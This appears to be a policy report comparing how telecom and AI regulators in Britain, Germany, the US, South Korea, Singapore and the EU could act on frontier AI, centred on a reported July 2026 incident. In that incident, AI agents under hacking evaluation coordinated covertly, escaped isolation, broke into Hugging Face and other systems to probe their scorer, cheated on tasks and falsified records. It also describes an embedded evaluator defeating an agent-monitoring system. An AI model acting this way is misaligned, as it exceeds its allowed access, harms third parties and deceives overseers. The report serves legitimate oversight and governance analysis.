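Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024, before the Act had passed, and Article 12 now gives it a legal basis that its British counterpart lacks. It belongs to the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory that helped develop Korea's digital mobile networks in the 1990s. At the launch the government planned for about 30 staff, fewer than the AI safety team at the EU's AI Office. The staff include policy specialists as well as testers. *Guidebook to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Chio, Song and colleagues, translates and explains the EU's code for Korean readers, so the institute is tracking rules stricter than those its own government enforces.

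The institute can advise the ministry, but only the minister can order changes. A test result can still lead to an order more directly than in Britain, where no regulator can act on most of the AI Security Institute's findings. This applies only to models that meet the three conditions, and the developer still has to provide access for testing.

Broadcasting and online platforms have a separate regulator, the Korea Media Communications Commission, which replaced the Korea Communications Commission in 2025. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* lists it, the ministry and the Personal Information Protection Commission among the authorities that write guidance on AI. If a man uses a chatbot to make a fake sexual image of a colleague and posts it on a social network, the ministry can ask whether the chatbot's provider labelled the image as AI-generated. The media regulator and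 the police deal with the image's spread.

The privacy commission has shown that an older law can sometimes affect a foreign AI developer quickly. In February 2025, almost a year before the AI Basic Act took effect, the Chinese company DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its chatbot app in Korea after the commission raised concerns about how the company handled personal data. But the commission's authority came from data protection law, which would not have let officials ask about the model's ability to write cyberattacks.

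### Singapore's voluntary frameworks

IMDA, formed in 2016 from separate telecoms and media regulators, was working on AI before the Korean law existed. Its Model AI Governance Framework, first published in 2019, advises companies on matters such as human oversight and explaining decisions to customers. In 2024 IMDA added a framework for generative AI, whose recommendations include incident reporting and independent testing. Its framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, advises companies to limit what an agent can access and to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval.

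IMDA's advice gives practical instructions to companies that want to be careful, but careless companies can ignore it because none of it is binding. The advantage is that IMDA can publish new advice quickly, without waiting for legislation. It issued its advice on agents eleven months before the British government began consulting on rules that might cover them.

IMDA also supplies testing tools. AI Verify, launched in 2022, combines software that checks models such as those used to score loan applications with a questionnaire about how the company manages them. Project Moonshot, from 2024, tests language models with benchmarks and with prompts designed to defeat their safeguards. A bank can use these tools to test its own chatbot and fix problems before customers see them. The tools don't give IMDA the right to examine a developer's unreleased model, and passing a standard benchmark is weak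 evidence of whether a model can plan an attack that the benchmark's designers did not think of.

Much of the specialist research happens outside IMDA. In 2024 the government made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University the country's AI safety institute. The centre had received S$50 million two years earlier, less than Britain's institute gets in a single year. It has run joint tests with institutes abroad, including tests of whether models' safeguards work in different languages. The language tests are useful in a country with four official languages, and joint testing lets Singapore learn about foreign models even though it has no power to demand access to them.

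### What IMDA can compel

IMDA's binding powers come from laws on communications and personal data. Since 2023 it has been able to make the largest social networks follow an online safety code, with fines of up to S$1 million, and to order them to block material such as child abuse images or terrorist propaganda. If someone posts a dangerous AI-generated video on one of these networks, IMDA can have it blocked in Singapore, but it cannot use these powers to make the model's developer test or change the model.

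IMDA has more power over developers through data protection law, because it also serves as Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission. The law covers foreign companies that collect or use personal data in Singapore, and the maximum fine for a large company is 10 per cent of its annual turnover there. For a developer earning S$200 million in Singapore, that is S$20 million, many times the Korean maximum for ignoring an AI order. These investigations have to concern personal data, though, so IMDA could ask what a developer did with its users' conversations but would have no similar basis for asking about biological weapons.

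IMDA therefore depends on cooperation to address frontier risks. Large foreign developers have some reason to cooperate, since Singapore is a regional base for many technology companies and its advice influences neighbouring governments. But if a developer declined to share its safety tests, IMDA could not use its telecoms or media laws to order their release to the regulator.

### Old institutions and new powers

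The communications background helped both countries get started. The Korean ministry had a telecoms laboratory that could house the safety institute, and IMDA had staff and industry contacts to work with from 2019. Neither authority's communications powers covered companies that train models. Korea gained power over them through the AI Basic Act, which requires developers to submit safety results and lets the minister order corrections. Singapore has spent longer building tools and expertise, but it has no comparable law and still relies on developers' consent.

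South Korea is only a partial example of a telecom regulator absorbing AI oversight. The ministry that oversees telecoms also funds scientific research and industrial development, and those roles may explain its AI expertise better than spectrum management does. The country's broadcasting and platform regulator, its closest equivalent to Ofcom, does not supervise the most capable models.

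## The July 2026 AI agent break-ins: which authorities could act

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. By the end of the month, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had disclosed incidents of their own. No communications regulator had power over any of these tests. The European Commission has power over the developers, but lawyers disagree about whether that power covers what they do in their own laboratories.

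### What the agents did

OpenAI's test asked agents to exploit flaws in software and retrieve hidden text as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

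Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed came from this group. Most agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they got it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

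The agents took full control of one Hugging Face server, ran code on dozens of others and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Between 13 and 19 July they broke into OpenAI's own research computers.

OpenAI missed several warnings. An internal team noticed an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call allowed the evaluation to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI already used software to monitor the written reasoning of many of its models, but had not turned it on for these tests. The company estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

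Anthropic then searched the records of more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. The UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned events in ten of its test runs, so the problem was not confined to commercial developers.

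Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the attack to its models on 20 July and disclosed this publicly the next day. Data protection and network security laws generally require the organisation that suffers a breach to report it. Hugging Face could describe the damage, but only OpenAI could find out which model had caused it and whether that model was attacking anyone else.

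### The European Commission's questions

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over model developers on 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the EU's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents (The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026)). The same day she told the AI Act's scientific panel that the AI Office had sent its first information requests to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026)). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

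Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to the summer's break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. The Office could require more, a practical advantage over Britain's Institute, which would have had to accept whatever the companies chose to provide.

By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had asked questions about the break-ins but announced no findings and ordered no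 changes.

### Does the AI Act cover a laboratory test?

The companies' best defence is Article 2(8) of the AI Act. Under that article, as quoted by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI says that the model mainly responsible was for internal research only.

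Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He added, in comments relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), that the Act's drafters had never envisaged agents escaping during tests. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as the company putting it into service.

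An unnamed Commission official said the Commission would not enforce the AI Act during the testing phase. But if a model escapes and affects the EU market, the official said, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". The official said this had happened with Hugging Face, and Euronews reports that the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

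The comparison explains why the EU would want this power, but it is weaker evidence that the Act grants it. Article 2(8) has no exception for tests that go wrong. It has one for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data. That describes a planned trial, and OpenAI did not plan to test its agents on Hugging Face.

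The Commission has better arguments elsewhere in the Act. Article 55 of the *EU AI Act* covers risks "that may stem from the development" of a model. According to Lexis+, a legal news service, developers have several duties during development under the Commission's guidance, such as documenting how they train and test a model. In July the European Commission (2026) stated that developers must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market. These duties would make little sense if the law covered nothing before release.

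But a developer can accept all of this and still argue that the duties apply only to models it eventually releases. On that reading, OpenAI has to document how it tested a model it sells in Europe, but has no duties to the EU for a research model that never leaves the company. This is a serious gap, because a company's most dangerous model may be one it has decided not to release.

Apollo Research argues that the Act can apply once a company uses a system internally, or once people in the EU use the system's output, which would narrow the gap. For instance, if OpenAI's engineers had been using the research model to write the company's software, the model would no longer have been merely under test. The argument would not cover a model that was only ever tested, so it depends on how OpenAI used the model outside the evaluation.

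The Commission's easiest route may be through GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. OpenAI says agents running on Sol reproduced part of the attack and copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The Next Web describes Sol as OpenAI's flagship at the time. If Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI could not easily claim that its tests came before release, and its duty to keep track of the model's systemic risks already applied. The Commission would then have to show that OpenAI breached that duty and that the breach contributed to the attack, although a different model did most of the damage.

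Timing could cause another dispute, because the Commission could not enforce developers' duties until after the break-ins. A company would probably object to a fine for what it did in July, but it would have less reason to object to questions about its present safeguards or an order to improve them. Even if the research exemption protects OpenAI from punishment for July, the Commission can still ask how the company prevents the models it sells in Europe from doing the same.

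### What an invited investigator could see

METR, which has no legal powers, produced the most detailed outside account of the attack. At OpenAI's invitation, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at the company between late July and mid-August. They read about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, using AI tools because each record was extremely long, and published a 91-page account on 26 August. By then the Commission had held its powers for only three and a half weeks.

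OpenAI chose the period the investigators could cover, 26 June to 13 July. This left out the earlier misbehaviour in training and most of the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where it notes otherwise. METR accepted no fee but used free access to OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate.

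METR also admits that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. A regulator with a right of entry would worry less about being invited back. But it would probably have to wait for lawyers to settle what it could see, and OpenAI might have been less forthcoming with a regulator that could fine it.

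METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would look for the training runs that encouraged the misbehaviour and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The AI Office has the legal tools for this kind of inquiry if the Act applies, but no communications regulator has comparable tools.

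OpenAI quarantined the research model, paused some training and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also now monitors the reasoning of its most capable models during tests that let them use tools. OpenAI took these expensive steps without waiting for an order, and it can decide when to end them.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the company endangered the public and that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A state can bring such a case without a specialised AI regulator, and the European exemption for research does not apply in an American court. But a contested lawsuit can take years.

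A legal nonprofit has also sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that it broke California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Laws against hacking usually require someone to have known that the access was unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Britain's Computer Misuse Act raises the same difficulty. The state's allegation fits an accident better because it concerns the precautions people at OpenAI took or failed to take.

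California also has SB 53, a law on frontier developers that, unlike the EU's Act, expressly mentions risks from a developer's internal use of its models. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. But developers must report a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody.

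Another part of the definition could apply. It requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and the developer was not running a test designed to produce such behaviour. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the records it checked, though only on a small scale. The state could argue that this was deception and that the test was about hacking, not deception. OpenAI could reply that a few false entries did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. The law would be clearer if breaking into another company's computers were itself a reason to report.

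### Federal agencies in the United States

The FTC has been the most active federal agency. By the end of September it had confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents, each over 50 pages long, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC wanted records of security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing material and privacy policies. Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives twelve days later.

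These demands are compulsory and apply to companies of every kind, so the FTC did not need a new law on AI. It regulates unfair and deceptive business practices. If OpenAI told customers that it kept dangerous models isolated, the FTC can ask whether that was true. It would have a harder case over the research model, because no consumer could buy or use it. OpenAI's marketing material may therefore matter more to the FTC's case than the details of the attack.

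CAISI, the federal testing body, could study the models but could not order OpenAI to stop a test. The Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic only after a release, and OpenAI had not released its research model. The FCC had no broadcast, robocall or unapproved radio device to act against. The agents' traffic crossed the internet, but that does not give the FCC authority over the computers at either end.

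### Why Ofcom and the Bundesnetzagentur had no case

The UK AI Security Institute had the expertise to understand the incidents and some direct experience of the problem, but it had no right to demand OpenAI's records. No outside AI regulator supervises the Institute's tests, so the public depends on it to report its own accidents, as it did in July.

Ofcom may regulate Hugging Face under the Online Safety Act, because people upload files there for others to download, which probably makes the site a user-to-user service. But the Act deals with illegal material that users may come across on a site. It gives Ofcom no role in a break-in to the site's servers, and no power over the company whose model carried it out. The duties that ministers plan for chatbots would not change this, because they would not cover laboratory tests.

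Germany's Bundesnetzagentur had been the country's main AI supervisor for one day when Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July. The agency checks AI systems that companies sell or use, which does not cover a developer's internal test in California. If German customers of Hugging Face had complained, the agency could have collected the complaints and passed them to the AI Office. The complaints would have helped the Commission show an effect on the EU market, as its legal argument requires.

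None of these regulators appears to have opened a case over the break-ins, and their statutes seem to give them no grounds for one.

### Attacks on a telecom network

Communications regulators could have acted if the agents had attacked a phone company, because they are responsible for the security of telecom networks. A law against weak network defences applies whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign state or a misbehaving AI agent.

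If OpenAI's agents had broken into a British mobile operator and obtained the passwords to its call-routing system, the Communications Act 2003 would have required the operator to report the breach to Ofcom if it was significant and take appropriate measures to limit the damage. The Act, which Parliament strengthened in 2021, also requires operators to take appropriate measures to find and reduce the risk of such breaches. Ofcom can inspect an operator's systems, order it to fix weaknesses and fine it up to 10 per cent of its relevant turnover.

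Section 135 of the same Act lets Ofcom demand information it needs for this work from people outside the telecoms industry who appear to have it. Ofcom could therefore ask OpenAI how the agents got in and what they took. That is a wider power than its online safety powers would suggest. But it would be limited to the attack on the operator, and Ofcom might struggle to enforce the demand against a company in California. Nothing in the Act would let Ofcom make OpenAI stop the test, retrain the model or monitor its agents. The operator could be fined for poor security while the developer faced no penalty from Ofcom.

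| What the agents break into | Ofcom's power over the victim | Ofcom's power over the developer |
|---|---|---|
| A British mobile network | Inspections, orders and fines for weak security | Questions about that attack |
| Hugging Face | Duties on illegal content only, if the site is in scope | None |
| A British hospital | None | None |
| The developer's own research computers | Not applicable | None |

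Network security law extends a little further when the operator buys AI. An operator that buys an agent to detect faults and reroute calls must manage the security risks from its suppliers, so it has good reason to insist on seeing the developer's test results before signing the contract. Ministers can also restrict operators' use of a supplier on national security grounds, as they did with the Chinese equipment maker Huawei in 2022. Developers that sell or want to sell to phone companies would have to take that threat seriously, but others could ignore it.

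The Bundesnetzagentur has a similar role in Germany, where it draws up security requirements for telecom networks with the cybersecurity agency and the data protection commissioner. Because it also regulates energy, it sets security requirements for electricity and gas networks, so an agent's attack on a German power grid would concern it more directly than an attack on a British one would concern Ofcom. In both countries, though, the regulator's power is over the company that runs the network.

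The FCC has a weaker version of this power and recently gave up some of it. In January 2025, after hackers linked to China broke into several American phone companies, it ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law obliged operators to secure their networks. A new majority withdrew the ruling that November. The FCC still requires operators to report serious outages and breaches of customer data, but they might not have to report an agent that explored a network without causing either.

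Better network security is useful even though it does not control what AI developers do in their labs, because it would protect people against AI agents from any source, including models that anyone can download and no developer can recall. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have attacked almost any company with a computer on the internet, so a regulator that hears only about attacks on phone networks would see a small and unrepresentative part of the problem.

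### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The discovery affects nearly every industry. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected.

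The companies told the US government first. On 2 December, three days before the public announcement, the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. The Record reported that the US government also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency saw no immediate threat either.

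No communications regulator had a publicly known role in receiving the discovery, checking it or deciding how much to publish, and with good reason. The work required people who could judge new mathematics and keep a secret, and both countries already had such people in their intelligence and cybersecurity agencies. If the companies had told every telecoms, banking and health regulator at the start, someone might have leaked enough for an attacker to repeat the discovery.

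Communications regulators will be more useful for the repairs. Phone and internet companies use cryptography to identify equipment, protect customers' data and secure the systems their engineers log in to. Once Ofcom and the Bundesnetzagentur are told which algorithms are affected, they can ask operators where they use them and press slow companies to replace them. In 2025, Britain's cybersecurity agency advised organisations to finish the replacement by 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish theirs in the first half of 2027, so a regulator might reasonably ask a national phone network to explain why it needs eight more years.

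## The cases compared: reach, staff, powers and coordination

Communications regulators in Britain, Germany, the United States, South Korea and Singapore have some role in AI policy, but none of their telecoms or broadcasting laws gives them general power over how a company trains or tests a model. The table compares them with two specialised bodies, the EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute.

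| Body | Companies within reach | What it can demand | Staff | Record with online platforms | View across sectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (UK) | Platforms, search services and pornography sites, including some chatbots | Documents, tests and live monitoring, for online safety only | 1,676, with about 450 added for online safety | 31 fines worth over £7 million; companies have paid £135,000 | None for AI |
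| AI Security Institute (UK) | None | Nothing; developers cooperate voluntarily | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | None | Tests capabilities that matter to many sectors |
| Bundesnetzagentur (Germany) | Companies that sell or use AI systems in Germany | Documents, data and source code of AI systems | 3,033, with about 34 on platforms and AI | 26 cases of its own in 2025, no fines | Copies of complaints from other AI supervisors |
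| AI Office (EU) | Developers of general-purpose models, and many AI products | Model parameters, source code and internal documents | 145, with 38 in AI safety | The Commission fined X €120 million after almost two years | Incident reports about the most capable models |
| FCC (US) | Broadcasters, telecoms carriers, makers of radio devices | Reports of outages and data breaches from operators | Roughly 1,400 to 1,500 in the early 2020s | No general power over platforms | None for AI |
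| Ministry of Science and ICT (South Korea) | AI companies, with extra duties for some developers | Documents and inspections | About 30 planned at the safety institute | A separate regulator handles platforms | Incident reports within 24 hours, under a draft rule |
| IMDA (Singapore) | Telecoms and media companies, large social networks, users of personal data | Information under communications and data protection law | No separate figure for AI | Binding online safety code since 2023 | Recommends incident reporting |

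### Old institutions and new laws

The two authorities with binding power over model developers, the AI Office and the Korean ministry, both received it from new AI laws. The age of the institution mattered less than what its statute covered, since the long-established Korean ministry can give orders to developers and Spain's new AI agency cannot.

The Bundesnetzagentur employs about twenty times as many people as the AI Office, but only 34 of them work on platforms and AI, fewer than the AI Office has on its safety team alone. The AI Office is the only body in the table that both tests models and can act on the results itself.

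The authorities differ most in their penalties, which are far heavier in the EU than in South Korea, and in how much they learn from one another. Their records of regulating platforms are less useful for choosing between the models of oversight, since neither Ofcom nor the Commission has dealt quickly with X.

### Twenty jurisdictions and 144 public bodies

Schwab and colleagues provide a broader comparison of nineteen countries and the EU, leaving out the United States and China. None of the twenty hosts a frontier developer by their definition. They chose the sample to cover different regions and levels of economic weight, and partly for the languages the team could read. It is not random, and they warn against generalising from it.

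Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources for laws, guidance, strategies and bills. They kept a document if it defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or dealt with a risk specific to such models. This left 101 documents. The researchers recorded every section on one of four subjects: assessing systemic risks, evaluating AI, prohibiting and monitoring certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They found 382 provisions and recorded 205 absences, where a complete search had found nothing.

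A language model helped extract about four-fifths of these records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction. The method measures what documents require, not what officials do, and it does not show whether an authority has the staff or money to use its powers. It also excludes defence and national security. The team drew its four subjects partly from the EU's AI Act, which partly explains the EU's good results.

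The documents name 144 public bodies with a role in governing AI. Governments created only 31 of them for that purpose. Another 84 already existed and later received a formal AI mandate, and the remaining 29 have older functions that happen to extend to AI. Nine of the 144 count as dedicated AI regulators, but five of those, including Britain's AI Security Institute, have no enforcement powers.

Only four of the 31 bodies created for AI have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates and a Kenyan office that so far exists only in a bill. Of all 144 bodies, 48 per cent have such powers, which implies that about 65 of the 113 older bodies do. That is 58 per cent, compared with 13 per cent of the bodies created for AI. Governments that want enforcement soon therefore have a reason to start with an existing regulator. But its powers usually apply to the companies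 it already supervised, which are rarely the ones that train models.

The 25 documents (of 101) that cover a single sector show the same problem. They contain 97 provisions. Only 25 provisions apply to AI providers, and four of these concern evaluation of the general-purpose model itself. Three are Singaporean and one is British, and none is enforceable.

Sectoral rules do have advantages in speed and enforceability. Five guidance documents from finance contain 15 of the sample's 55 enforceable recommendations. A bank in the Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks its licence, although the guidance is not formally law. In Chile, companies at first resisted a consumer agency's recommendation on transparency, but chatbots on commercial websites now identify themselves as AI. Neither authority had to wait for a new AI law. Schwab and colleagues conclude that these advantages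 come "at the cost of reach", because a central bank can tell its banks how to use a model but cannot tell the developer how to build it.

They also found that every incident-reporting duty requires one company or public body to report on what it controls. No authority in the sample is responsible for combining reports from different providers, so a fault that appears in several models may go unnoticed. Some financial rules already require firms to group incidents to find a common cause.

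### Arguments for existing regulators

Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy officer, argued for relying on existing regulators in *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*, written for The Hill in 2023, a week after she testified to the US Senate alongside Sam Altman. She argued that a railway regulator understands railways, while a new AI agency would take years to set up and would know nothing about them. She wanted Congress to make "every agency an AI agency" and to add a centre of expertise that would advise the agencies but not regulate. Her plan would put most duties on companies that use AI, which suits a supplier such as IBM, but she is right that regulators need to know the sector. A hospital regulator is much better placed than a software tester to judge whether a missing line in a discharge letter could kill someone.

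That knowledge is less useful when the regulator can't examine the product. *Supervising what you cannot inspect* (Juneja and Sane, 2026) describes how banks used to score borrowers using a short list of factors with fixed weights. A supervisor could trace each factor to the bank's own documents and ask why it was there. Banks now rent AI models instead of building them. The supervisor can still ask the bank how it uses the model, but the bank may not know how the developer trained it or what the latest update changed.

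American bank supervisors have acknowledged part of this problem. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and another banking regulator replaced their guidance on model risk. According to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, the new text excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Despite their long experience of supervising models and close relationships with the banks, the regulators left banks to decide for themselves how to handle the newest kind.

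A regulator's standing relationships also have to be with the companies that develop the models. Ofcom deals regularly with Google and Meta about YouTube and Instagram, and those contacts might help it find the right person to ask about a model. But the people responsible for a video site are unlikely to be the ones who test new models for hacking ability. Ofcom has no comparable relationship with a developer that sells its model only to other businesses.

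Existing regulators have working procedures for investigations, confidential documents and appeals. These help considerably in overseeing AI products, because officials can adapt methods they know. The Bundesnetzagentur can apply its experience of product checks to a hiring tool, and it has already persuaded many online services by letter to fix breaches. Officials have fewer existing methods to adapt for frontier models. Any regulator, old or new, has to establish what counts as a reliable test of a model's ability to attack a power grid and how to defend the result in court.

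Having several regulators also reduces the damage if one is slow, weak or under political pressure. Ofcom could not investigate how the standalone Grok made illegal images, but Britain's data protection authority could. In the United States, the FTC and the state of California both opened cases against OpenAI after the break-ins at Hugging Face. But this works only if at least one regulator has power over the company. In Britain, several authorities could have helped the victims of break-ins like those at Hugging Face, but none could have ordered the developer to stop the test.

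*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) finds that a system led by existing regulators can fit its rules to the harms in each sector, but only if the regulators have suitable authority and resources. Ofcom lacks authority over frontier developers, and the Bundesnetzagentur has not yet received funding for the 43 AI posts it needs.

### Arguments for a central body

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for rules on the most capable models, gave three reasons to treat them separately: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse is hard to prevent once people are using a model, and its capabilities are hard to stop from spreading. All three favour an authority that can act on the developer before release, when it still has only one company to deal with.

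In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the American policy analyst Dean Ball gives an example of what happens without such power. Suppose criminals use AI agents to commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law covers only uses of AI, the police have to respond to each fraud, while the developer may have little or no duty to prevent the next one. The example is especially persuasive because Ball opposes a central government regulator.

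The best reply comes from Wang and colleagues, who argue that rules based on technical properties, such as a model's size, may look far-reaching and still be too vague to ensure meaningful oversight. This is a good reason not to ask a central body to decide whether a model is "fair" in every possible use, but a weaker objection to specific tests, such as whether the model can break into a copy of a hospital network.

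*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes another response, which is to regulate large developers instead of individual models. Ball points out that developers update their models almost weekly. Thresholds based on the computing power used in training also missed early "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from further training after the initial run. A law that covered a developer's conduct as a whole could include models the developer never releases, and could have avoided the dispute over whether the AI Act's research exemption covers OpenAI's tests. But lawmakers would still need a rule for choosing which companies to regulate, and a small firm with a dangerous model might not meet it.

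A central body does not automatically have power abroad, either. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's paper on possible British legislation, *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, concludes that safe development probably requires direct regulation of foreign companies. It adds that a good domestic law can also influence foreign developers by example. A new British regulator would have some leverage over companies with offices and customers in London, though less than the Commission has. A central regulator in a small country might have to rely on another authority's test results.

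The shortage of experts is the strongest practical argument for centralisation. If the EU divided the AI Office's 38 safety specialists equally among its member states, each would get one or two. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of policing, argues that few people can design good evaluations of general-purpose AI, and that police forces, suppliers and advisory boards cannot each build a team of them. It recommends one independent body with regulatory authority over the technology's use in policing.

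According to the same study, the drawback is that the central evaluator may become the only organisation able to check its own work. If all the specialists are in one office and they choose a poor test, nobody outside may notice. Publishing the methods would help, as would paying a second team to repeat a sample of the tests. The AI Office can also use outside experts and receive warnings from its scientific panel. These precautions require some expertise elsewhere, so a government should put most, but not all, of its testers in one place.

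### Capture and political control

Regulatory capture, in which an authority starts to serve the interests of the companies it supervises, can happen without bribery. Ball argues that officials in a technical field know less than the companies and find it hard not to defer to them. He is at least as worried about other lobbies. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies may all fear competition from AI, and a single regulator would give them one place to press for rules that protect their work. They might, for example, ask for a rule that a licensed professional must review everything an AI system produces in their field.

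A narrow remit would reduce this danger. A lawyers' association would gain little from lobbying a body that may act only on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But remits tend to grow. The AI Office now supervises chatbots and some hiring tools as well as models, so more groups have a reason to lobby it. Existing regulators are vulnerable too, and often have decades of close contact with their industries.

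Ball also expects governments to underfund a central body. He cites the agency that enforces American export controls on AI chips, which was underfunded and using outdated computers as of 2025, despite support from both parties. The example is fair, but Germany has had the same difficulty with an existing regulator. Ball would instead have the government authorise several private organisations to compete to certify developers. Developers that joined would be protected from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse. This might bring in private money, but developers could choose the least demanding certifier unless the government intervened.

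Political control is a more serious objection, because an authority that can stop a dangerous model can also stop one whose answers annoy the government. A president or minister has to pressure only one office. The Commission faces the different temptation of going easy on American developers during a trade dispute. Spreading power among regulators limits the damage if one of them gives in to pressure.

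The lack of a regulator does not protect companies from political pressure, however. The US government had no specialised AI regulator when it restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the legal publication Lawfare, neither the developers nor, apparently, the government thought this improvised approach was working. Companies would be better protected if decisions came from a regulator that had to publish its reasons and defend them in court, rather than from an official in a private telephone call. The regulator's leaders would also need protection from dismissal, which American law no longer gives them.

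### Continuous supervision of developers

Most outside tests of frontier models take place shortly before release, so they can miss what a developer does with its models in-house, where the July break-ins began. Bank supervisors work more continuously. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills defines supervision as strong powers to gather information combined with discretion over how to act on it. A bank supervisor can read internal documents and question employees at any level without first suspecting a breach, and can examine a new product before its launch and require changes.

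Wills would apply this method to AI through a law that barred developers from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they accepted supervision. Developers would report regularly on their work, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more information, observe meetings and spread good safety practices among companies. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence. They could begin lightly and become stricter as they learned more, which is useful when nobody yet knows what the permanent rules should be.

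A small trial suggests that regular access could reveal faults outsiders would miss. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one employee of the evaluator METR spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The tests showed that changing a single software setting made Anthropic's system misidentify the agents' activity, so monitoring could miss it. Someone testing the model from outside would probably not have found this fault because it was in the company's systems.

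Charnock and colleagues recommend that outside evaluators work inside developers continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They also recommend that serious unresolved problems go to the company's board and, as the practice matures, to a government body. Developers have begun to accept part of this voluntarily. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors.

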